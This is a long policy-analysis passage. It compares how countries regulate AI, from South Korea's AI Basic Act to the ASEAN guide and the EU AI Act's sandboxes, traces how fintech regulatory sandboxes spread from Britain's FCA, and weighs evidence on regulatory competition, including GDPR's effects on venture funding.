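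The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the accord leaves room for innovation in safety as well as in capability. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after a run of hacking incidents. Musk said the executives had more or less agreed to grade each other's homework.

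The original text had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed with a White House task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The dates make it easier for outsiders to see whether a company has kept its word, which is more than most voluntary AI frameworks offer. The accord's final paragraph also states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

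### Mixed and contrary cases

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like Japan's law, it promotes the industry, but it also imposes duties on companies. They must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI or "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for medical care, hiring and loan decisions. Operators of high-impact systems must manage risks and provide human oversight, and developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks. Large foreign providers must appoint a local representative.

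Korea's law is binding under the definition used so far, because the science ministry can investigate companies, order them to stop or correct a breach, and fine them. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), hundreds of times below the EU's ceiling for comparable breaches, and a large developer would hardly notice it. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The orders matter more, because a company that has to suspend a service loses revenue. Meanwhile, the US government has been pressing South Korea over its digital rules.

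Taiwan's AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026, is closer to Japan's. It sets principles such as transparency, fairness and accountability, requires the government to build a system for classifying risks, and leaves each ministry to adapt the rules in its own field. It includes no fines for companies. The ministries can write binding rules later, so the Act could lead to stricter regulation.

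Vietnam and Kazakhstan have adopted stricter rules, although both also want to attract the AI industry. Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, in force since March 2026, that sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, and violators may face administrative penalties, compensation claims or prosecution. The law also provides for a regulatory sandbox and a national AI development fund. Kazakhstan's law, in force since January 2026, bans some uses of AI outright, including manipulation that people cannot notice and scoring citizens by their social behaviour. Companies must label AI-generated content and may face administrative fines if they do not.

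El Salvador has the most purely promotional AI law. Its legislature passed the law in February 2025 to attract AI developers. The law sets up a national AI agency and protects developers, including open-source ones, from legal liability when other people misuse their work. This protection works like a safe harbour, and competition for investment is a likely explanation for rules of this kind.

Brazil is the main counterexample in Latin America. Its Senate passed Bill 2338 in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The bill would ban AI systems of "excessive" risk, set obligations for high-risk ones and give the data protection authority a coordinating role. Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation, or 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue.

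The last column of the table lists any outside source that official documents name as a basis for the policy. "None known" means only that no such reference has been found. One may still exist, because drafting papers sometimes include information that the law leaves out.

| Jurisdiction | Main text and date | Duties on companies | Penalties | Outside source named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | White paper, March 2023 | None new | Existing law only | OECD AI Principles |
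| Singapore | Model framework, 2019, with additions up to January 2026 | None new | Existing law only | OECD and EU principles |
| India | Governance guidelines, November 2025 | None new | Existing law only | None foreign |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, June 2025 | Cooperate with government measures | None | Unnamed "international norms" |
| United States (federal) | Orders of December 2025 and June 2026, accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | None | None known |
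| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | Notice, labels, risk management | Up to 30 million won | None known |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | None direct | None | Unnamed international standards |
| Vietnam | AI law, in force March 2026 | Assessment of high-risk systems | Administrative or criminal | None known |
| Kazakhstan | AI law, in force January 2026 | Labels, banned uses | Administrative fines | None known |
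| El Salvador | Promotion law, February 2025 | Mainly incentives | Shields developers from some claims | None known |
| Brazil | Bill 2338, Senate vote in December 2024 | Risk-based duties | Up to 50 million reais or 2% of revenue | Survey of OECD countries' rules |

### What national strategies have in common

Laws and guidelines cover only some countries, so researchers who want a wider picture usually compare national AI strategies. Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers did this for 56 countries in an LSE Business Review article that Spill republished. They scored each country's latest strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They scored meaning rather than keywords, so two strategies with different vocabulary could score similarly. They also built two composite measures. The first is the balance between ethics and regulation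 and growth and innovation, and the second is how much a strategy emphasises practical delivery.

The countries fell into four clusters.

- The largest puts weight on ethics and regulation. It includes France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and New Zealand.
- A growth-oriented cluster contains the United States, Britain and Australia, but also Italy, Sweden, Bangladesh, Brazil and Ethiopia.
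- A third, which stresses the economy and public services, has China alongside India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia and Peru.
- Finland, the United Arab Emirates and three others touch only lightly on every theme.

The permissive governments are spread across the clusters, none of which is an American, European or Chinese bloc. New Zealand is grouped with Germany; Britain and Australia with the United States; and India, Japan and Singapore with China. Brazil, whose Senate passed one of the stricter bills, is also in the United States' cluster. A country's strategy is evidently a poor guide to whether it will impose fines. New Zealand's talk of ethics and regulation is consistent with its ministers' refusal to write a new law, because they are referring to existing laws.

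The results also depend on which document represents a country. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan for the United States, and they acknowledge that the White House's shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on the map. Small distances between countries therefore mean little, since one government can occupy two positions within a year.

Faveri and Bhasin also tested whether countries' strategies resemble the strategy of their region. They compared 74 national strategies with three regional ones, from the African Union, the EU and the Nordic-Baltic countries, by marking whether each item in their codebook appeared in each text. They could use only public documents in English, and counted a country's updated strategy separately.

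African national strategies match their regional strategy most closely. Only two national goals were missing from the African Union's text, and both the national and regional strategies emphasize growth, skills, ethical use and data protection. EU members agree with the Commission on regulation, skills and economic ambition, but many give less weight to diversity and inclusion and more to human rights and national security. The Nordic-Baltic countries' strategies share the broad ethical values of their regional text but little of its practical content.

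The African Union adopted its continental strategy in 2024, after several members had already published their own, so the close agreement within Africa may not come from diffusion through a regional body. The continental strategy may instead summarise what members had already chosen. The EU text in the comparison is later still, from 2025. Showing regional influence would require evidence that strategies written after the regional text resemble it more than earlier ones do.

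Faveri and Bhasin found that 61 of the 74 strategies aim to build national capacity and 59 want the country to become an AI leader, while fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation. In *Charting the AI Landscape*, Radu (2026) closely read 25 strategies from different regions and income levels and similarly found that a pro-innovation approach dominates. Most of these governments defer to existing international standards, and only a minority aim to lead on them. Countries with such strategies can still adopt strict laws, as Vietnam's case shows.

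### Documented borrowing and resemblance

Three of the eleven jurisdictions in the table name an outside source for their approach. The British white paper builds on the OECD AI Principles. Singapore presents AI Verify as consistent with OECD and EU principles. In Brazil, the committee of lawyers that drafted the original text behind the bill surveyed AI rules in more than thirty OECD countries. Two more, Japan and Taiwan, refer to international norms or standards without naming any. India's guidelines name a domestic source for their seven principles, a 2025 report for the Reserve Bank of India on AI in finance.

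For the other five, the only evidence of borrowing is similarity to other countries' rules. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan regulate by risk, as the EU does, and Kazakhstan's banned uses overlap with the EU's. These similarities seem too specific to be pure coincidence, and committee papers or interviews may well document the link. The American texts and El Salvador's law have less in common with other countries' rules.

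The sources that governments cite do not explain their permissiveness. New Zealand also based its strategy on the OECD Principles, which makes them the most frequently cited common source among the permissive governments. But EU countries endorsed the same principles, and the EU's AI Act uses a definition of AI that closely follows the OECD's. The principles can explain why strategies in countries such as New Zealand and the UK mention transparency and accountability, but not why some governments enforce these with fines and others do not. The four mechanisms have to account for that difference.

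Japan, like New Zealand, has made a written commitment that depends on what other countries do. Its Act requires the government to review the law in light of international trends in AI policy and take any measures the review shows are necessary. Unlike New Zealand's promise, the clause doesn't favor looser or stricter rules, so if enough of Japan's partners adopt binding rules, the law gives ministers a reason to do the same.

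## Imitation and learning, from fintech sandboxes to AI guidelines

Light AI rules are too new for anyone to have followed their spread for long, but regulatory sandboxes, another permissive design, have a longer history. In November 2015 Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced a sandbox for fintech companies, which use new technology to offer services such as payments, loans and insurance. The first companies entered in 2016, and within four years regulators in 57 countries had announced sandboxes. Economists later measured how the British companies fared, and the publication dates of their studies show whether other governments could have known that the sandbox worked when they adopted it.

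### How the British sandbox works

A company normally needs the FCA's authorisation before it can lend money or advise investors in the United Kingdom. The sandbox lets it test a product on a limited number of real customers first. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* and *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* describe the steps.

1. The company applies with a testing plan. The FCA looks for a genuinely new product, a clear benefit to consumers and a reason why the company needs a regulator's help. The company must also have the resources for the test and a way to protect its customers.
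2. FCA staff decide within two to three weeks whether the application deserves a full assessment. A panel of senior officials then accepts or rejects it, usually within another 8 to 12 weeks.
3. A case officer spends about four weeks preparing the test with the company. If the product falls under financial law, the company applies for a restricted authorisation, which covers only the agreed test. The FCA can also give individual guidance or waive some of its own rules, according to *The Role of Regulatory Sandboxes in FinTech Innovation* (2025).
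4. The company tests the product for about six months, within the agreed limits.
5. Within three months of finishing, the company submits a final report. If the test succeeded, it can ask the FCA to lift the restrictions and become a fully authorised firm.

The safeguards depend on the product. CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation* describes companies that tested automated financial advice, often with qualified advisers checking the software's output. One company sent customers an automatic report on suitable investments but told them not to act on it until they received a second message.

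The British sandbox is less permissive than its name suggests. The FCA says it is "not regulatory exempt", and accepted 118 of the 375 companies that applied for the first five rounds. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reports a survey in which most participants found the authorisation process daunting and many had trouble finding willing customers for their tests. The sandbox gives companies a supervised way into a strict regime, and after leaving they must follow the same rules as everyone else.

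### Seventy-three sandboxes in four years

The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries, including some that regulators had announced but not yet opened. Its yearly figures, which total 72, show 18 sandboxes created in 2016–2017, 40 in 2018–2019, and 14 in the first half of 2020. About 70% were in emerging and developing economies.

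Besides Britain's, the earliest sandboxes on the Bank's timeline are those of Australia, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Abu Dhabi. English common law influenced all five legal systems, and their regulators could read the FCA's documents without translation. Either imitation or competition could explain this pattern, since Hong Kong, Singapore and Abu Dhabi are financial centres that compete with London for the same firms. By 2020 the connection with common law had disappeared. The Bank counted 29 sandboxes in civil-law systems, 23 in common-law systems, 20 in hybrid systems and one in a system of religious law.

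Regulators might also have reached the same idea separately, since all of them faced the same kind of new company. The Bank for International Settlements paper *Funding for fintechs* puts the fintech share of capital raised in global equity deals at 5% by 2020, up from less than 1% in 2010. But earlier regulators had dealt with this problem in other ways. In 2004 the central bank of the Philippines let two telephone companies try out mobile money under close supervision, and issued general rules five years later. The trial had no application rounds, entry criteria or fixed exit. After 2016, dozens of regulators chose a scheme with the same name and basic stages, which is hard to explain without copying.

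They did change the details. Test periods range from two weeks to two years and are most often one year. Singapore accepted applications all year round from the start, while the FCA took companies in groups until 2021. In 2019 Singapore added a fast track that lets low-risk products begin testing within 21 days.

Several organisations promoted the sandbox design. In 2018 the FCA proposed a global sandbox, which led to the Global Financial Innovation Network, founded in January 2019. The FCA still chairs the network, which has more than 90 members. ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes* traces the network's cross-border tests to the British sandbox. The World Bank runs exercises in which officials practise on invented applications, and 21 people took part in one in Rwanda in 2019. British aid helped seven Pacific central banks write joint sandbox guidelines. The *FinTech Regulatory Sandboxes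 Capacity Building Summary Report*, written for APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies, lists steps for setting up a sandbox. Much of what passed through these documented channels between governments was advice on how to run a sandbox.

### Adoption before evidence

Research on whether sandboxes worked probably does not explain their early spread, because the first two systematic studies appeared only in June and November 2020. The World Bank's timeline of new sandboxes runs to about April of that year, so almost none of the regulators on it, and perhaps none, could have read either study before acting.

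Officials did have weaker evidence. After the British sandbox's first year, the FCA said it was too early to judge the overall impact but saw signs of success, according to FF News. *Could Taiwan's new regulatory sandbox spur innovation in its financial services industry?* (Chen, 2018), a note from a Taiwanese law firm, reported that 90% of participants in the first British round had gone on to market. But the FCA had chosen those companies partly because they were ready to launch, and nobody knew how many would have launched anyway. Even this evidence was new at the end of 2017, when 18 sandboxes already existed.

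Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, followed 56 British participants from 2014 to mid-2019. Companies entered in five groups, at least five months apart, so the economists could compare those already in the sandbox with those that would join later. In simplified form, their model is:

y = β·E + θ + τ + error

Here y measures the capital a company raised in a given quarter, and E is 0 before the company enters the sandbox and 1 afterwards. The term θ stands for everything about the company that does not change, and τ for everything that affected all companies in that quarter. The coefficient β is the change in y after entry that θ and τ do not explain.

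Cornelli and colleagues found that companies raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, over the two years after entering the sandbox. The chance of raising any capital in a quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. The second result is more reliable because the 15% figure depends partly on how the economists handled zeros. Companies raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, so the economists added 1 to every amount before taking logarithms. They also found that 75% of the sandbox companies were still operating in early 2022, compared with about 60% of similar companies outside it.

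Companies did not enter the sandbox at random, as Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge. The FCA picks the applicants it finds most promising, and it does not publish the names of those it rejects, so researchers cannot compare companies that just got in with those that just missed out. The difference in survival may therefore show that the FCA is good at choosing companies, whether or not it helps them.

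Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tried to separate these two effects. They paired each participant with a fast-growing company of the same age in the same industry, which gave 46 pairs for comparing company accounts and 38 for comparing fundraising. Participants did better than their partners, but no better after the sandbox than before it, which suggests that the FCA had chosen stronger companies. Cornelli and colleagues started from the same five groups but got a different before-and-after result, so the estimated benefit to participants seems to depend on which companies and data a study includes.

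Hellmann and colleagues did find that after a company entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry and raised more money. They suggest that other companies can copy a solution the regulator has already accepted, such as a short online quiz through which investors certify themselves. But sandbox companies tend to be in industries that attract many fast-growing start-ups anyway, so it is less certain that the sandbox caused the increase.

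The research across countries is weaker. Goo and Heo (2020), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry*, compared venture investment in nine countries that had adopted sandboxes with nine that had not, including the United States, Germany and China. Total investment in the adopting countries rose by an average of 37.7%, and the average deal grew by 86.4%. They found no significant effect on the number of deals. Eighteen countries are too few to rule out other causes, and governments may have adopted sandboxes because their fintech industries were already taking off. Goo and Heo also count India as an adopter in data that end in July 2018, although according to the World Bank its regulators launched their sandboxes in 2019. A master's thesis by Ojeda Plasencia (2023) found no significant effect of sandboxes on fintech equity funding from 2013 to 2021.

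These studies all measure what happened to companies. None shows whether customers were better off or whether regulators wrote better rules, and Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to assess the effects on consumers. The studies also contain very little evidence on whether sandboxes make risky products safer.

The British results may also be hard to reproduce elsewhere. In the study by Cornelli and colleagues, small and young companies gained more, and much of the extra money came from foreign and first-time investors, who find it hardest to judge a start-up. Companies whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less. The sandbox seems to have helped by reassuring investors and guiding newcomers through the rules. Another regulator can copy the application form quickly, but it will take longer to persuade foreign investors to trust its approval.

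### Taiwan, the Baltic states and Morocco

Taiwan adopted its fintech sandbox through a new statute, which Tsang and Chen (2022), in *Understanding policy diffusion mechanism of financial regulatory innovation*, call the first of its kind in a civil-law system. They found that earlier adopters provided essential references and sometimes helped directly with the legislation. They conclude that competition, learning and imitation all played a part.

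A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2020) emphasises imitation. Taiwan's legislators faced public demand for action on new technology, and Britain, Australia and Singapore offered apparent success stories to copy. Because many people assume that common-law countries have better financial rules, the legislators did not have to convince voters that the borrowed design would work. The timing fits this explanation, since Australia's sandbox had attracted only one start-up in its first seven months and had shown little success when Taiwan's legislators were looking for models.

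Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are small neighbouring countries in the European Union. Lithuania adopted a fintech sandbox in 2018 and Latvia in 2021, but Estonia, which has the strongest reputation of the three for digital government, did not. *To sandbox or not to sandbox?* (Raudla, Juuse and colleagues, 2025) attributes the differences mainly to individuals who campaigned for the policy, influence from abroad, and officials' views of what the law allowed and what their agencies could manage.

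In 2016 Estonia's financial supervisor set up a working group that guided fintech start-ups through the rules and proposed changes to them. By 2019 Estonia was planning a sandbox with the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Bell's *EBRD and Estonia are working on their first sandbox* presented it as a way to find out what works. Raudla and colleagues still classify Estonia as a country that has not used a sandbox. More recently, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia Opens Latitude59 with Sandbox Framework for Legal Exemptions*, Estonian officials presented a broader scheme at a start-up conference and compared it with Tokyo's.

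*Choosing Not to Experiment* extends the comparison to 30 European countries, 11 of which adopted a supervised sandbox for live tests. The study marks each country as having or lacking certain conditions, then tests whether any condition always accompanies adoption, and none comes close. Six of the eleven adopters have the same profile as countries that did not adopt. This counts against the idea that each government was simply responding to its own circumstances, since similar countries should then have chosen alike. It does not prove that governments copied one another, because the study may have missed a condition that mattered.

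The same study finds a clearer pattern among countries without sandboxes, which usually had other ways to help fintech companies or lacked the administrative support that a sandbox needs. The most common alternative is an innovation hub, an office that answers companies' questions but does not supervise tests. *Is There Enough Sand in the Sandbox?* (Dardykina, 2025) cites the EU's financial supervisors, who counted 41 hubs and 14 sandboxes in October 2023.

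Morocco is the clearest example of learning. Its central bank studied sandboxes from 2017 with help from the World Bank and decided against one. Results abroad were mixed, with few fintech companies operating after their tests. Most of the applications the bank had received already fitted existing law, and the others needed a change in the banking law, which a sandbox could not provide. The bank set up a single contact point for fintech companies instead. In a statistical model, Morocco would appear uninfluenced by foreign examples, although its officials had examined them more carefully than many adopters did.

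### Sandboxes without applicants or staff

About a quarter of regulators launched a sandbox without first studying whether they needed one, according to United Nations research that the World Bank cites. Some then received few or no applications, and some closed their sandbox and tried something else.

The first version of Australia's sandbox shows that lighter rules do not guarantee demand. A company that met the conditions only had to notify the securities regulator, but the limits on what it could test were so tight that almost nobody used the scheme. The government later doubled the exemption period to 24 months and allowed more kinds of product. The FCA's sandbox demands much more of applicants but had more of them than it could accept.

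Staffing was another problem. The FCA had nearly 100 people working on fintech, though not all of them on the sandbox, while the Reserve Bank of India had a dedicated sandbox team of four or five. Estimates of a sandbox's cost ranged from $25,000 to $1 million. The World Bank reports that many officials badly underestimated the work, and warns that an understaffed team may miss risks to consumers. A regulator may also lack the capacity to write proper rules for companies leaving the sandbox, and those companies can then operate under lighter rules than their established competitors.

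International cooperation did not solve these problems. The Global Financial Innovation Network received 40 applications for its first cross-border test and chose eight companies to develop a plan, but none of them completed a test. Each regulator had its own application process, and the companies could not satisfy them all.

A government that adopts a policy it cannot carry out, or that nobody has asked for, is probably not acting on evidence about results. The World Bank says some authorities wanted to emulate their peers. It also describes the sandbox as a signal that a country is open to innovation, and even an empty sandbox can send that signal for a while. The signal might be meant for other governments, which would fit imitation, or for investors, which would fit competition. *Regulatory sandbox as a frontier for innovation and sustainability* (2025), a review of 40 articles, concludes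 that sandboxes are effective in countries that already have a lot of fintech activity.

### From OECD principles to an ASEAN guide

AI guidelines spread through a small number of international texts. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and a month later the G20 governments endorsed principles drawn from them. This brought in China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, which are not OECD members. Under the principles, AI should be fair, transparent, secure and accountable, but each government can choose between guidance and law. Governments can therefore endorse them while committing to very little, which helps to explain why they spread so fast.

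The OECD text also recommends that governments consider controlled environments for testing AI systems before using them on a larger scale, which are essentially sandboxes. The OECD made this recommendation a year before the first study of what fintech sandboxes had achieved. Governments that endorsed the text were accepting the sandbox on a respected organisation's recommendation, which is a typical route for imitation.

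Singapore's framework for companies, by contrast, first appeared in January 2019, four months before the OECD Principles. Singapore therefore cannot have copied the finished text, though an OECD expert group was already working on drafts. When Singapore later described its testing toolkit as consistent with the OECD's principles, it was aligning an existing approach with an international standard. A researcher who compared the two texts without checking the dates might conclude that the OECD had inspired the whole policy.

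The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) then clearly borrowed from Singapore. The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which ministers endorsed in Singapore in February 2024, organises its advice to companies under the same four headings as Singapore's framework, in the same order. It also uses Singapore's method for deciding how much human control a system needs, based on the probability and severity of harm. In 2025 ASEAN added a guide to generative AI whose nine themes match those of Singapore's 2024 generative AI framework.

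Singapore had collected case studies of companies that used its framework. The studies show how a bank or a hospital might apply the advice, but not whether the advice prevented any harm. ASEAN governments could learn from them that the framework was workable and that large companies would accept it, but they had to rely on Singapore's reputation for the claim that it made AI safer.

ASEAN governments also had the EU's model to consider. In July 2023 Reuters reported that the EU had sent officials to talk to at least ten Asian governments, including those of India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines, hoping they would follow its planned AI Act. Many preferred to wait or wanted something more flexible. That October, Reuters described a draft of the ASEAN guide that was voluntary and, unlike the EU's law, had no category of unacceptable AI. Despite lobbying from a large trading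 partner, ASEAN kept to a voluntary approach.

ASEAN had sent the same draft to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment. An IBM executive welcomed its close alignment with other frameworks, such as the voluntary one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies therefore saw the text before ministers approved it, but this does not show that they changed it. The draft was already voluntary, as ASEAN policies generally are, and its structure came from Singapore. Measuring the companies' influence would require comparing the draft with the final guide and with the comments, which ASEAN has not published.

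The guide did not commit ASEAN's members to permissive rules. Vietnam endorsed it in 2024 and passed a binding AI law less than two years later.

### AI sandboxes under strict and light rules

The EU rejected the voluntary approach but adopted the sandbox. Article 57 of its AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The idea came from financial regulation, and Dardykina objects that nobody made a genuine effort to evaluate the existing EU sandboxes before extending them to AI. The study by Cornelli and colleagues had been public for five months when the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. But it examined start-ups' fundraising in one country, while the Act's main aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

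Under the Act, a company agrees a plan with the national authority, develops or tests its AI system under supervision, and then receives a report it can use to help show that the system complies with the law. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines for breaches of the Act during the test. It remains liable for any damage it causes, and the authority can stop the test if it finds serious risks that can't be reduced. The duties that apply when the company sells the product stay in place.

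Under a decree of November 2023, before the Act became law, Spain invited companies to try out the planned requirements for high-risk systems in a sandbox. Participants took on duties that did not yet bind anyone, so the sandbox prepared them for strict rules and relaxed very little.

In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues explain why a strict law might need such a scheme. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, and the technical standards that will make them precise are unfinished. A rule that a system must be robust, for example, does not specify which test an engineer should run. In a sandbox, companies and officials can work out what the rule means for a particular product, and officials can pass the results to the people who write standards and amend the law. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some legal uncertainty is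 useful because it leaves room for this learning. The EU has already changed the Act's sandbox provisions through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws.

In the United States, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 uses the word "sandbox" for something much more permissive. An AI company could ask for a waiver or modification of federal rules that hinder it, for two years at a time and up to ten years in total. A ten-year waiver is closer to a change in the law than to an experiment. The FCA normally allows six months for a test. The World Bank recommends no more than a year, with the option to extend, so that a test does not become a licence the company never qualified for.

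Whether a sandbox makes regulation lighter depends mainly on the rules that apply outside it, the length of the exemption, and what a company must do to leave. Sandboxes offer companies the most where the ordinary rules are strict, because there are more duties to be exempted from. Countries without a general AI law can still use a sandbox for products that existing law covers closely, such as medical software or financial advice. The number of AI sandboxes would therefore be a poor measure of how far permissive rules have spread. Spain and Vietnam would score as permissive, while New Zealand could have no sandbox and still impose fewer duties on developers than either.

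The lack of evidence matters under both kinds of regime. Allen (2025), a law professor who examines sandboxes as a place for regulators to learn, considers the benefits of innovation in fintech and generative AI limited and warns against making innovation a goal of regulation. A sandbox team whose success depends on attracting companies has a reason to be lenient with them. Governments could check for this by publishing the names of rejected applicants, the harms during tests and the rules that officials changed as a result. The FCA keeps rejected applicants confidential, which protects those companies but prevents researchers from making the most useful comparison, between rejected and accepted applicants.

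## Competition for investment and pressure from companies

Officials who set up sandboxes often hoped to show investors that their country welcomed business, and ministers defend light AI rules in the same way. The fear of losing investment could explain why countries adopt similar permissive rules, even if the fear is mistaken. Governments compete mainly over policies that investors can link to their own returns. For AI rules, that link depends on how much the rules cost a company compared with the other factors it considers when deciding where to build.

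### Threats, pledges and lobbying

Politicians and journalists use "investor pressure" for several kinds of company behaviour that need different evidence.

A company can threaten to build or sell elsewhere. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days the company said it had no plans to leave. Threats are easy to make, so a company's later actions are better evidence. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study the politics of AI regulation, point out that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. European users then have to wait for the models or go without them, but delaying a launch does not move a laboratory or a data centre out of Europe.

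A company can also announce an investment alongside a government deal. Both sides then want the total to look large, and it may include money the company would have spent anyway.

Companies that lobby try to change the draft law directly, without having to move investment or threaten to. Researchers can sometimes trace the effect by comparing successive drafts.

### The race-to-the-bottom argument

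The argument that competition drags rules downwards has five steps, each with its own assumption.

1. A strict rule raises a company's costs. The increase has to be large enough to affect where the company builds.
2. The company moves to a country with lighter rules. This makes sense only if moving frees it from the strict rule, and a rule on sales applies wherever the seller is based.
3. The first government notices the loss, or fears one, and relaxes its rules. Ministers must blame the rules rather than taxes or electricity prices, and must value the investment more than the protection they give up.
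4. The second government relaxes its own rules further to keep its advantage. The two must want the same investment and be unable to agree on a common minimum.
5. Both end up with weaker rules than they wanted and roughly the investment they started with. This assumes that both wanted strict rules in the first place. A government that would have chosen light rules without any rivals has lost nothing.

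An invented example shows how the incentive to relax rules depends on how much investment would move. Suppose two countries each have AI investment worth 4 and each values its strict rules at 3, for a total of 7. If one relaxes its rules, it gives up the 3 and attracts a share m of the other's investment, so it ends with 4 + 4m. That is more than 7 only if m is above 0.75. If m is 1, the first country relaxes, the second follows to get its investment back, and both end with 4. If m is 0.2, a country that relaxes alone ends with 4.8, so neither has a reason to relax first.

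A government gains by undercutting its rival when m times the rival's investment is worth more than the protection it gives up. A country that valued its rules at only 0.5 would relax them even if m were 0.2. Ministers act on their estimate of m, so companies have an interest in persuading them that it is high.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives two reasons why strict AI rules may drive only a modest amount of capital out of the EU. As capital moves elsewhere, more money goes into the same opportunities there, so returns fall. The rules also make it harder for new rivals to enter the EU market, which could make successful companies' profits there more secure. The same barriers could make the market less innovative over time, so a small outflow of capital wouldn't prove the rules harmless.

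### What the GDPR did to venture funding

The best evidence on m comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which authorities have enforced since May 2018. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. They used a difference-in-differences design:

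effect = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

The American figures stand in for what would have happened in Europe without the GDPR. If monthly deals fell from 100 to 95 in the EU and rose from 100 to 115 in the United States, the estimated effect would be −20 deals, even though the EU lost only 5. The estimate is right only if European deals would otherwise have grown as fast as American ones. One reason to doubt this is that a large cut in American corporate tax took effect in January 2018, a few months before the GDPR.

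The economists have revised the work several times, and both the co-authors and the figures have changed. ITIF, an American think tank, publicised the first draft in *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), six months after GDPR enforcement began. DCI promoted a later analysis in a press release, *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*, and AdExchanger covered the journal article in *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR*. The June 2025 revision, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separates American investors from European ones.

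| Version | Deals covered | Change in number | Change in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, November 2018 | EU technology ventures | −18% | More than −50% |
| Analysis in the DCI release | EU ventures | −26.1% a month | −33.8% per deal |
| Journal article, 2021 | EU ventures | Negative | −36% |
| Revision, June 2025 | EU ventures, US lead investor | −20.63% | −13.15% |
| Revision, June 2025 | EU ventures, EU investors | −12.98%, not significant | −4.50%, not significant |
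| Latest revision | EU ventures in data-exposed industries, US investors without EU partners | −19.2% | Not given |

The rows measure somewhat different things, but the estimates for the number of deals range from roughly 13% to 26%, while those for money range from about 5% to over 50%. A few very large deals can greatly change the total amount invested. This problem is probably worse for AI, where mega-deals made up about 73% of global investment value, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). A comparison of two countries' AI investment in a single year may therefore mostly reflect a few deals.

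The latest revision, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), deals better with the tax problem. It uses a triple difference, which repeats the calculation for industries that depend less on data and subtracts that result from the one for data-heavy industries. This removes the effect of anything that lifted all American industries equally, such as a general tax cut. The estimated decline is still about a fifth.

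Some of the decline came from American investors changing roles. Jia and colleagues found that the probability of a joint deal between EU and US investors rose by about 37%, mainly because Americans joined as junior partners to European lead investors. They attribute the shift largely to uncertainty about how courts would interpret the GDPR's principles and how large platforms would comply, since many platforms announced their plans only around the date the law took effect.

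The data end in 2019, so they don't show whether investors returned once the rules became familiar. Wagman and Jia acknowledge support from Data Catalyst, an American policy group. This support is no reason to reject the results, but estimates from other teams would be useful. None of the versions estimates the value of the privacy that Europeans gained.

If m for data-dependent start-ups is around 0.2, the GDPR pushed some investors away, and a government that cares little about privacy might gain by offering lighter rules. The 0.2 figure is probably an upper bound, because some of the missing deals never happened anywhere and so didn't benefit a rival country.

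### Studies of AI rules and the case for clarity

Evidence on AI rules themselves is thinner, partly because most of the EU's duties for high-risk systems will not apply until late 2027. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, is an event study of companies' share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Companies with a deeper presence in the EU and faster AI hiring earned higher returns than others. The effect was stronger for companies working on high-risk AI and for those with earlier experience of compliance.

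Investors apparently expected companies that already knew how to deal with EU regulators to gain an advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that strict rules simply drive capital out. But the study compares companies, so it can't show whether the EU as a whole gained or lost. An advantage for established companies may also be a disadvantage for new ones.

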